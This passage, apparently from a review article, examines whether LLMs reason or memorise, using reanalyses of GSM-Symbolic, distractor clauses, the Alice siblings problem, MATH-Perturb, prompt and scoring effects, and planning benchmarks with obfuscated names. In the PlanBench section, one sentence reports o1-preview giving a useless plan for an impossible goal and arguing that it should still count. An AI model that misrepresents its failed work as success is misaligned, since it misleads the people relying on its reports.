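Another problem is that the original score comes from only 100 questions. A model that would get 80% of all such questions right could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 variant scores. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the original and variant scores are both uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues stand by their method in an appendix, but grant that their results would not be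 statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the experiment again on 20 of the 25 models and analysed it with a method that allows for the shared templates. They fitted a mixed model, which in the usual shorthand is Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id). Written out, it is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \,\text{Variant}_{ij} + u_i$$

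Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the LLM correctly answers version $j$ of question $i$, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Variant is 0 for the original question and 1 for a variant. The term $u_i$ accounts for the difficulty that all versions of question $i$ share. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the remaining effect of being a variant, and it is negative if variants are harder for the LLM than originals.

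To estimate the uncertainty in $\beta_1$, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the statistical model, 2,000 times for each LLM. They drew whole templates rather than single answers, so a template on which an LLM always fails counts as one unlucky draw rather than several.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. With 20 tests, about one should look significant by chance, and after correcting for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. Gemma-7b, which had lost 24.4 points in the original table, lost 0.3 points.

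Scores fell on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. The test could easily miss a modest drop, since one model lost 7.1 points without reaching significance, so the models without a significant drop may still have found the variants harder. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model faced the same 100 original questions. If those happened to contain easier numbers than the variants, all the models would lose a few points.

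The originals did have smaller numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, and that models could do arithmetic in that range almost perfectly. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets and found a clear shift upwards in the variants. They then gave each question a score for its load of digits:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

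$\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. Maya's 12, 5 and 3 apples give 1.08 + 0.70 + 0.48 = 2.26, while 112, 45 and 30 apples would give 5.18. The researchers added $\gamma$ to the mixed model for the eight LLMs with a significant change. For four of them, whether a question was a variant then no longer had a significant effect. A model can do a piece of arithmetic correctly on its own and still get it wrong within a word problem, but that is more an error of calculation than of reasoning.

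Długosz and colleagues also tested those eight models on the same questions with four other prompts. The original prompt had eight worked examples whose solutions began "Let's think step by step". One new prompt reworded the solutions, another divided them under the headings Given, To find and Solution, and two asked for a Python program, which a computer then ran. For five of the models, the effect was not significant under any of the four new prompts. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants with both ordinary-language prompts but not with either Python prompt, which suggests that it struggled with the arithmetic.

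Some of this disappearance is expected, because the researchers retested only the models that had shown a significant effect the first time, and a group chosen for extreme results usually looks less extreme on a second test. They also left out OpenAI's four models, the longer questions and a separate test with irrelevant clauses. All the models they tested are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. So the reanalysis shows that the changed names and numbers are weak evidence against reasoning in these small models, but it can't show how current models would perform.

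A newer experiment points the other way. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) wrote software that uses an LLM to extract the formula behind a word problem, choose new small numbers and calculate the new answer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

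These drops are surprisingly large for such models, and two features of the design could inflate them. The software made variants only from problems that a model had answered correctly. A model that gets a random 5% of answers wrong would score 100% on the selected problems and 95% on the variants, even if changing the numbers had no effect on it. The software also works out the right answers without human annotation, so an error in an extracted formula would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Barker and colleagues filtered the variants to catch such errors, but having people solve the variants that the models got wrong would be a more convincing check.

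### Irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* found that models became less accurate when a question included an extra clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause generally didn't help.

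One objection is that a reader might reasonably expect the small kiwis to matter, since school problems rarely include a number for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 of the ordinary variants. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant or whether a sensible person might take it into account.

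With all 945 clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant, and on those questions accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. One of the 117 mentions a bulk discount for 50 or more anchors in a question about a smaller order. A model has to check the order size to rule out the discount, so not all 117 were trivial to ignore.

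This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, especially as it includes the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. But the filter was very strict. It removed a clause saying that some items "were on sale for €12 each" the month before, which most people would ignore if asked about the price now. In a similar question from the original test, school supplies were 10% cheaper last year, and the model has to work out what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is hard to defend as a sensible reading of the question. The two judges in the newer experiment also often disagreed. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%, although the drop vanished with either selection.

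A cleaner way to add irrelevant facts is to build the problem as a graph of quantities and include some that aren't needed to calculate the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that the extra facts still affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training with strong distractors made models more resistant, including on kinds of problem they hadn't been trained on.

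### Alice's brothers and sisters

Small changes can matter much more than they did in *GSM-Symbolic*, even in a very easy problem. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, the answer is 7, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They used four versions of the problem with different small numbers and asked each version at least 30 times per prompt.

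GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never. Each version was asked repeatedly, which makes this more convincing than the differences between single answers in *GSM-Symbolic*. A model that was right half the time on both versions would be very unlikely to produce such a gap by chance. The pattern appeared with several prompts. On average, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, and most other models did far worse.

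Nezhurina and colleagues then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The large differences between versions mostly disappeared, and models that had failed the original problem did well. So the models could read the numbers, tell that Alice is a girl and add one. The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognise that the four versions have the same structure. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show why particular numbers caused the failure.

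Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, answered all four versions almost perfectly. It then did badly on a similar, then-unpublished problem with both Alice and a brother called Bob. The researchers suspect that the original problem had leaked into its training data. To test whether leakage could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. It also became good at the original but stayed poor at the version with Alice and Bob.

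For reasoning models, the researchers used versions less likely to have leaked, including one about male and female friends. The models did much better than ordinary LLMs but still varied from one set of numbers to another. Their scores on this problem had little to do with their scores on hard mathematics:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
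| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A score of 0.3% on such an easy problem probably means the model misread the question in the same way nearly every time. That is still a failure, but a different one from reasoning that works only occasionally. OpenAI's o1-preview did better and varied much less, though leakage may have helped it. All these models are now well out of date. The researchers acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so the results show that models with high scores can have such gaps, but not how common the gaps are.

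### Edits that break the old method

A model can cope with new numbers by following a template. To test for more than that, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 PhD students write two slightly edited versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. One version kept the method and changed the answer. The other changed the problem just as little but made the original method fail.

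In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and someone picks three at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 choices work and the probability is 1/36.

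Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that the three must be sitting together, but then gave the old answer of 1/12. When the researchers asked the model the question 20 times, it was right half the time, and about a third of its mistakes were of this kind.

| Model | Original | Same method | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
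| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Edits that kept the solution method the same barely changed the accuracy of the two reasoning models, but lowered that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5 to 6 percentage points. Among the 18 models, MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, showed the clearest sign of memorisation. On problems from the public training set of MATH, its accuracy fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on versions that kept the method. On problems from the test set, its accuracy was already low, at 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the edited versions.

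The bigger drops in the last column are harder to interpret, because the researchers designed the edited problems to need deeper mathematics, and a good student would also lose marks on them. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorisation, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, taken from problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's errors and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a memorised method. Both models therefore do sometimes misapply memorised methods, but 20 answers per model give only a very rough estimate of the percentage of errors this explains. A stronger test would match each edited problem with an unrelated new problem that people find equally hard. If a model did worse on the edited one, its memory of the original would be interfering.

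Showing a model the original problem with its solution could also mislead it on the edited version. Here the models overlooked a detail that mattered, rather than acting on an irrelevant one as they did in the kiwi problem.

### The prompt and the scoring

Changes to the format of a prompt shouldn't matter at all. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Sclar and others, published in 2024, which found that small changes of formatting could alter a model's accuracy enormously, whatever its size or family. Later researchers found the same for changes as trivial as letter case or the choice of separator. The reanalysis of *GSM-Symbolic* contains an example of its own. These are two models' scores on the 100 original questions, with the change in points when they went on to the variants:

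| Prompt | Phi-2, originals | Phi-2, change | Llama-3-8B, originals | Llama-3-8B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | −20.3 | 55.0% | −7.6 |
| Reworded solutions | 45.0% | −8.0 | 21.0% | −4.4 |
| Given, To find, Solution | 63.0% | −17.0 | 16.0% | −2.8 |
| Python | 63.0% | +3.6 | 48.0% | +7.1 |
| Python with headings | 66.0% | −2.2 | 49.0% | +0.9 |

The choice of prompt changed Llama-3-8B's score by up to 39 points, while new names and numbers lowered it by at most 7.6. The model could still do arithmetic when the prompt asked for headings, but with both of the low-scoring prompts it often gave no answer. The researchers think it couldn't manage an unfamiliar format while also solving the problem. Judging the model by the 16% score alone would badly underestimate its arithmetic.

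Changing the order of the premises in a logic problem can also lower a model's accuracy, even though the order doesn't affect what follows from them. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that shuffling the premises could reduce accuracy by over 30%. Models did best when the premises came in the order in which a proof would use them. Any solver with limited memory has more to keep track of when the premises are shuffled, so some loss is compatible with reasoning, but a loss that large on a short problem is harder to explain this way.

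When researchers replaced the right option in multiple-choice tests with "none of the other answers", models' accuracy fell. One possible explanation is that the models had learned to recognise the right option, which was no longer there. But the edit also makes the questions harder, because the solver has to rule out every other option instead of stopping at one that fits. Researchers could separate these explanations by making the same replacement in newly written questions. A larger drop in accuracy on the old questions would suggest that the models had relied on recognition.

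Any of these drops may reflect how the experimenters scored the answers rather than how well the model reasoned. Software usually has to extract the answer from a paragraph of text, often by taking the last number. Suppose a model correctly writes, "Maya has 10 apples left, 2 fewer than she started with." The software would take 2 as the answer and mark it wrong. If one prompt leads the model to end with the answer and another doesn't, the scores will differ even though the model solved the problem both times.

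*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) makes this argument about prompt sensitivity in general. Scores varied much less from prompt to prompt when an LLM judged whether each answer had the right meaning than when scoring relied on rigid matching or compared probabilities. Part of the reported sensitivity therefore came from the scoring. This doesn't explain the results on the siblings problem, because the researchers told models exactly how to write the answer and the models could do so.

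A result from a single prompt is best treated as applying only to that prompt. A more informative report would use several prompts chosen in advance, give the average and range, and compare originals with variants under each prompt separately. For Llama-3-8B in the table, the average change is −1.3 points, with a range from −7.6 to +7.1, which gives a very different impression from the first row alone. The report should also state the rule for finding answers and count missing answers separately from wrong ones. Researchers with many prompts can add the prompt to the mixed model, as Długosz and colleagues did with the question, but with five it is simpler to print all the results.

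### Right answers to damaged questions

Keeping its accuracy after an edit can be a bad sign for a model if the edit removed information needed to answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from tests of language understanding. In these tests, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The committee approved the budget in March" and "The committee never discussed money" become "The approved the in" and "The never discussed". A careful reader could no longer tell how the sentences are related, but a model might still guess "contradiction" because of the word "never", and would often be right.

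The researchers measured how much of its performance above chance a model kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third with three options. A model that scores 90% on the intact sentences and 62% on the damaged ones keeps about half of its accuracy above guessing.

The researchers tested eight LLMs, including several from 2026, and compared them with older, smaller language models that they had trained for the task. On MNLI, a popular test, every system that answered without first reasoning kept 36–72% of its performance after the edit. The same systems kept only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Such a large difference between tests suggests that robustness to an edit isn't simply a property of the model.

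It seems unlikely that the explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI and recognised its sentences even without nouns. The public training data for the OLMo models contained the first sentence of 21% of MNLI items, compared with 72% in one part of ANLI. Items whose first sentence was in that data were no more robust than the others.

To test the rival explanation, the researchers created 368 items that no model could have seen, based mostly on new Wikipedia pages. LLMs wrote some of the second sentences in MNLI's style and others without its telltale words, and volunteers checked the labels. All eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style. When the researchers instead removed the small telltale words, such as "not", and left the nouns and verbs, the advantage reversed. The models had been using shortcuts that MNLI's writers had created by accident.

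The scoring method affected this result too. When the MNLI items had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Measured by plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its performance, but it kept 49% after the researchers corrected for its preference for that answer.

Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, didn't fit the pattern. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, and with intact sentences it did better on ANLI, which has fewer shortcuts, than on MNLI. This might mean reasoning makes a model rely less on such shortcuts, but the result comes from one model on 400 items per test, and the researchers advise caution.

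Models can also stay accurate on altered questions by using what they already know, as they did for many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical set without these clues. An experimenter who deletes words or changes numbers therefore has to work out beforehand how a model that reasons from the text should perform. If the deleted words determine the answer, such a model should do no better than chance.

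## Planning, and what remains when names lose their meaning

Obfuscation replaces the names in a question with arbitrary ones. Unlike deleting words, this doesn't remove information a solver may need, as long as the question states all its rules and each name always gets the same replacement. A solver that works only from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on having read about similar situations should do worse on the obfuscated one. Planning suits this test because the problems come with complete rules and a program can check any answer.

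### What a planning problem consists of

A planning problem has objects, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal is met.

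Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact and the actions, and another gives the objects, initial state and goal of a particular problem. The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. In PDDL, the action of putting block x on block y looks like this:

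```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand must be holding x, and y must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, x has nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state and applies the actions in order. If the current state is $s$, an action $a$ is allowed only if all its preconditions are in $s$, and it produces the new state

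$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{del}(a)$ is the set of facts that the action makes false and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ the set that it makes true. The program accepts the plan if every action was allowed and the last state contains the goal. Most researchers use a checker called VAL. It doesn't compare the plan with a reference answer, so an unusual plan counts if it works.

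### Three blocks under two sets of names

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. It doesn't work to deal with the two parts of the goal in whatever order they come. If A goes onto B first, B can no longer move because A is on top of it. If B goes onto C straight away, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. The shortest plan has six steps:

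| Plain action | Obfuscated action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast c from a | The hand holds C |
| Put down C | Succumb c | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | Attack b | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | Overcome b from c | B is on C |
| Pick up A | Attack a | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome a from b | A is on B, which is on C |

The obfuscated names come from Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests designed for LLMs. "Province" means that a block has nothing on top of it, "planet" that it is on the table, and "harmony" that the hand is empty. The goal in the example becomes "a craves b, and b craves c". Under the rules given to the model, it can attack an object only if province and planet are true of that object and harmony is true. Afterwards, pain is true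 of the object and those three facts are false.

Words such as "attack" and "craves" could mislead a model, because their meanings are irrelevant to the problem. Another version uses random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj", which have no distracting meaning but are long, and one miscopied character makes the plan invalid. So obfuscation probably makes the problem a little harder even for an LLM that reasons from the rules. Obfuscation makes no difference to a classical planner, a conventional program that searches through the possible states for a plan.

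### The finding that LLMs could not plan

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. After one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a state and a list of actions and asked it to describe the resulting state. This required no planning, but GPT-4 was correct only 31.8% of the time. Many of its planning failures may therefore have come from losing track of the blocks.

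By September 2024, the best ordinary LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of these problems, but no ordinary LLM reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, also gave GPT-4 a key that explained what each strange word stood for. They expected that a model able to combine reasoning steps would translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back. GPT-4 solved only 10%. A perfect translation would have brought it to about 35%, its score on the plain problems.

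*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) concludes from results like these that LLMs can't plan or check plans by themselves. It also argues that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning, but this objection is much weaker once a model writes a chain of thought.

OpenAI's first reasoning model changed the picture within months:

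| Test | Best ordinary LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as an approximate reasoner, in contrast to earlier "approximate retrievers", but they did not think its gains were robust. On 110 plain Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. On 100 problems with impossible goals, such as having C on D and D on C, it labelled 27% as impossible and produced a complete but useless plan for 54%. One response included the argument that part of the goal had been true at some point during the plan and so should still count. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, in a fraction of a second each.

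### New tasks for models and classical planners

The conclusion that LLMs can't plan no longer holds for the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares LLMs with classical planners on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include delivering packages, operating a lift and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The 2026 version of the study includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the tasks are far bigger than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and the longest plans have more than 1,000 steps.

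Each LLM received the PDDL files, one solved example task from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline in research on LLM planning.

| Solver | Solved, plain | Solved, obfuscated |
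|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

To obfuscate the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved almost as many of these tasks as the best classical planner. Its 11-task lead on the plain versions is less important because it depends on how much time and memory the planners had.

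The two models at the bottom of the table are the only non-reasoning models. Their scores agree with the earlier finding, so Kambhampati and his colleagues were largely right about the models they tested. But the newer results show that their conclusion doesn't hold for LLMs in general.

### Whether the model recognised the domains

In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which domain the random strings disguised. For example, it identified Sokoban from rules about pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognised four of the domains and never recognised the other four. If it coped with obfuscation by recalling what it knew about familiar domains, obfuscation should have reduced its performance much more in the four domains it didn't recognise.

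| Domain | Recognised | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini, plain | Gemini, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (deliveries) | Yes | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | No | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (a lift) | No | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | No | 31 | 16 | 15 |
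| Spanner (collecting tools) | No | 30 | 45 | 44 |

The number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 (6.7%) in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 (5.0%) in the others. This is good evidence that recognising the domain was not the main reason for its success.

The comparison has weaknesses. A model may recognise a domain without mentioning it in its chain of thought. The two groups also contain different kinds of task. Childsnack and Spanner plans repeat the same short pattern many times, so a model that finds the pattern may not need to know the domain. Each model also had only one attempt at each task, so differences of a few tasks could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with obfuscation than without it, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld.

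Even so, the model can't have been repeating stored plans, because the tasks were new and it had to write the answers in strings invented for the test. The result strongly supports the premise that models can still answer correctly when a problem's surface wording changes, at least for this model in these eight domains. The model also comes close to passing the renaming test that Kambhampati set to check his view that LLMs do approximate retrieval.

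The result doesn't show whether the model is retrieving known methods. In Blocksworld, it often uses a well-known strategy: put every block on the table, then build the goal from scratch. This always works but can waste moves. The model must still work out which block is free at each step and which one the goal needs next, so knowing the strategy isn't enough to produce a plan.

Gemini's results by domain also suggest that it is better at using such strategies than at searching. It beat Scorpion Maidu by 21 tasks in Childsnack and 15 in Spanner, where plans are repetitive. It lost by seven in Sokoban, where boxes can only be pushed, so a careless move can leave one permanently stuck in a corner. It also lost in Miconic and Rovers, but some plans there run to well over 1,000 steps, so length may have been the main obstacle.

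### Why some models lose more than others

A study from October 2026 seems to contradict the Gemini result. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested a model on the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones each time:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
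| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The problems and their shortest plans stayed the same, so the names are the only plausible cause of the fall. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 40 problems.

The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary LLM from 2024, and it could write at most 2,048 tokens. It lost 41% of its successes after the renaming, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Harder problems can't explain the difference, because Qwen's had at most eight blocks. More thorough renaming can't explain it either, because Debnath and colleagues kept the original object names, while Gemini's tasks replaced those with random strings too. The remaining possible explanations are the model itself and the space it had to write out its reasoning.

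*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) helps separate these explanations. On 300 Blocksworld puzzles, renaming reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 92% to 18%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did well on both versions. It has fewer than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, so a model doesn't need to be large to solve renamed puzzles. But QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one, so a limit of 2,048 would have cut it off long before it finished.

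To work with meaningless names, a model therefore most likely needs both a long chain of thought and training that makes good use of it. A long chain of thought alone isn't enough, since some other reasoning models of moderate size did poorly on the renamed puzzles. Running Debnath and colleagues' 40 problems on one reasoning model with several token limits would test this directly.

How well a model plans in general doesn't fully predict how much obfuscation hurts it either. GPT-5 solved more plain tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved 26% fewer when they were obfuscated, compared with 12% fewer for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model that solved any plain tasks solved fewer when random strings replaced the names, so meaningful names still help even the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, which may explain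 part of its remaining loss.

### Domains that no model had seen

Another way to reduce the role of memory is to invent a domain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two. In one, the solver assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity. In the other, it finds beds for hospital patients, some of whom need isolation, and each transfer leaves a dirty bed. The models read the rules in ordinary English, with meaningful names for the actions, and their plans were checked for validity against a hidden PDDL version.

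The researchers used only ordinary LLMs, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, because they were comparing prompting methods designed for such models. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to think step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks across the two new domains and three familiar ones. The new domains weren't consistently harder than the familiar ones.

This is some evidence against the view that models can plan only in domains they have read about. However, the shortest plans in the new domains have between 2 and 11 steps, while those in Logistics, one of the familiar domains, have up to 63. The new tasks may also have been easier in other ways, which could hide an advantage of familiarity. A better comparison would match the tasks on plan length and on how often one part of the goal interferes with another, and include reasoning models.

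All the models did worse when they had to carry out actions one at a time instead of submitting a complete plan. GPT-4o's best score fell to 40.0%. The environment was no harder, since a model could still ask for the full description, make a plan and follow it. But the models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and most failed attempts ended with an action that wasn't allowed. A score for complete plans may therefore overstate how well the same model would do as an agent. In 360 attempts at ten impossible tasks, counting both ways of working, the models recognised that the task was impossible only 32 times.

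### What the comparison with classical planners leaves out

An LLM cannot guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan if one exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 plain tasks. The study also counted any valid plan as a success, even if it was longer than necessary. Some classical planners can prove that they have found a shortest plan, which no LLM can guarantee by itself. In practice, the best models' plans are often close to the shortest. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 frequently produced the shortest possible Blocksworld plans in cases where LAMA gave longer ones. Gemini 3's failures became intermittent as the problems grew. The researchers also rewrote the Blocksworld problems as abstract puzzles about changing a graph, to remove the familiar setting.

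LLMs also need far more computing resources. The classical planners used one processor core and typically needed seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 requires over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. This is a good reason not to use LLMs for problems already written in PDDL, though it isn't evidence about whether they reason.

It is still unclear how well success extends to larger problems. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, both models' accuracy had fallen to 20% or less. Apple's researchers had reported a similar collapse with older models. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 477 blocks. The Flash models are cheaper and weaker, and they were given descriptions in English as well as PDDL, but nobody has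 shown that these differences explain the gap. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on Jiang and colleagues' problems would help to show whether they do.

Every test of this kind also takes place in a fully specified world. The solver knows all the relevant facts, each action has a predictable result, and nothing changes unless the solver acts. People who plan a trip or a building project have to find out the facts and decide which ones matter. An LLM's broad knowledge may help there, but a PDDL score doesn't measure that.

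### Pairing a model with a verifier

Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed the LLM-Modulo framework, in which an LLM suggests a plan and a separate program, such as the verifier VAL, checks it. If the plan fails, the verifier reports what went wrong and the LLM suggests another. The system returns only plans that pass, so any plan it returns is valid as long as the problem is described correctly.

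Kambhampati and colleagues reported that an LLM given up to 15 rounds of feedback from a verifier solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. A verifier can reject bad plans, but the model still has to come up with a good one.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tried the same arrangement with o1-preview in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. On the 110 longer Blocksworld problems, its success rate rose from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds. On Sokoban it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, and the cost of running the 55 puzzles rose from $43 to $203. The Blocksworld improvement is too large to come from repeated guessing alone, so the model was probably using the feedback. Eight independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would solve a problem about 88% of the time, and less often if some problems were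 harder than others.

Another approach leaves the search to a conventional program. When Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to translate Blocksworld descriptions into PDDL for a classical planner, the model scored 100% even with 100 blocks. The planner ran out of time on larger problems, so they counted a correct translation as a success. The score therefore shows that the model described the problems accurately, not that the combined system always produced a plan in time. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that a system combining Qwen3-32B with symbolic planning methods solved 74.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and 78.7% of those with random names, while an LLM planning directly solved none.

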